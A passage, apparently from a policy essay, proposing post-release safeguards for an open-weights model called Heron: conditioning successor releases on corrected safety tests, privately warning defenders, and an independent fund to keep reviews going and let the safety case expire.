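The most useful of these is probably the decision about the next model, which the developer fully controls. If Heron turns out to be more dangerous than the safety case claimed, the tests that missed the danger would probably miss it again in a successor. The developer should therefore commit, before publishing Heron, to withholding any successor's weights until it has explained the error and corrected the tests. A company that has already announced its next open release will be under pressure to go ahead anyway. Goemans and colleagues list similar pressures as a defeater in their template, namely the strong incentives against shutting down a model or withdrawing it from the market.

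Warnings work only if someone is ready to receive them, so the developer should make arrangements with the cyber agency and the suppliers before release. If Heron then helps attackers exploit one type of flaw, defenders can fix that type first. A public warning could reveal to attackers what Heron is good at, so the developer should usually warn defenders privately before announcing anything.

All of this costs money for years after the release, and the developer may lose interest in an old model or go out of business. Before releasing the model, the developer could put the money for reviews and emergency help into a separate fund run by an organisation that would still exist if the company failed. That organisation could also declare the safety case expired if the developer did not.
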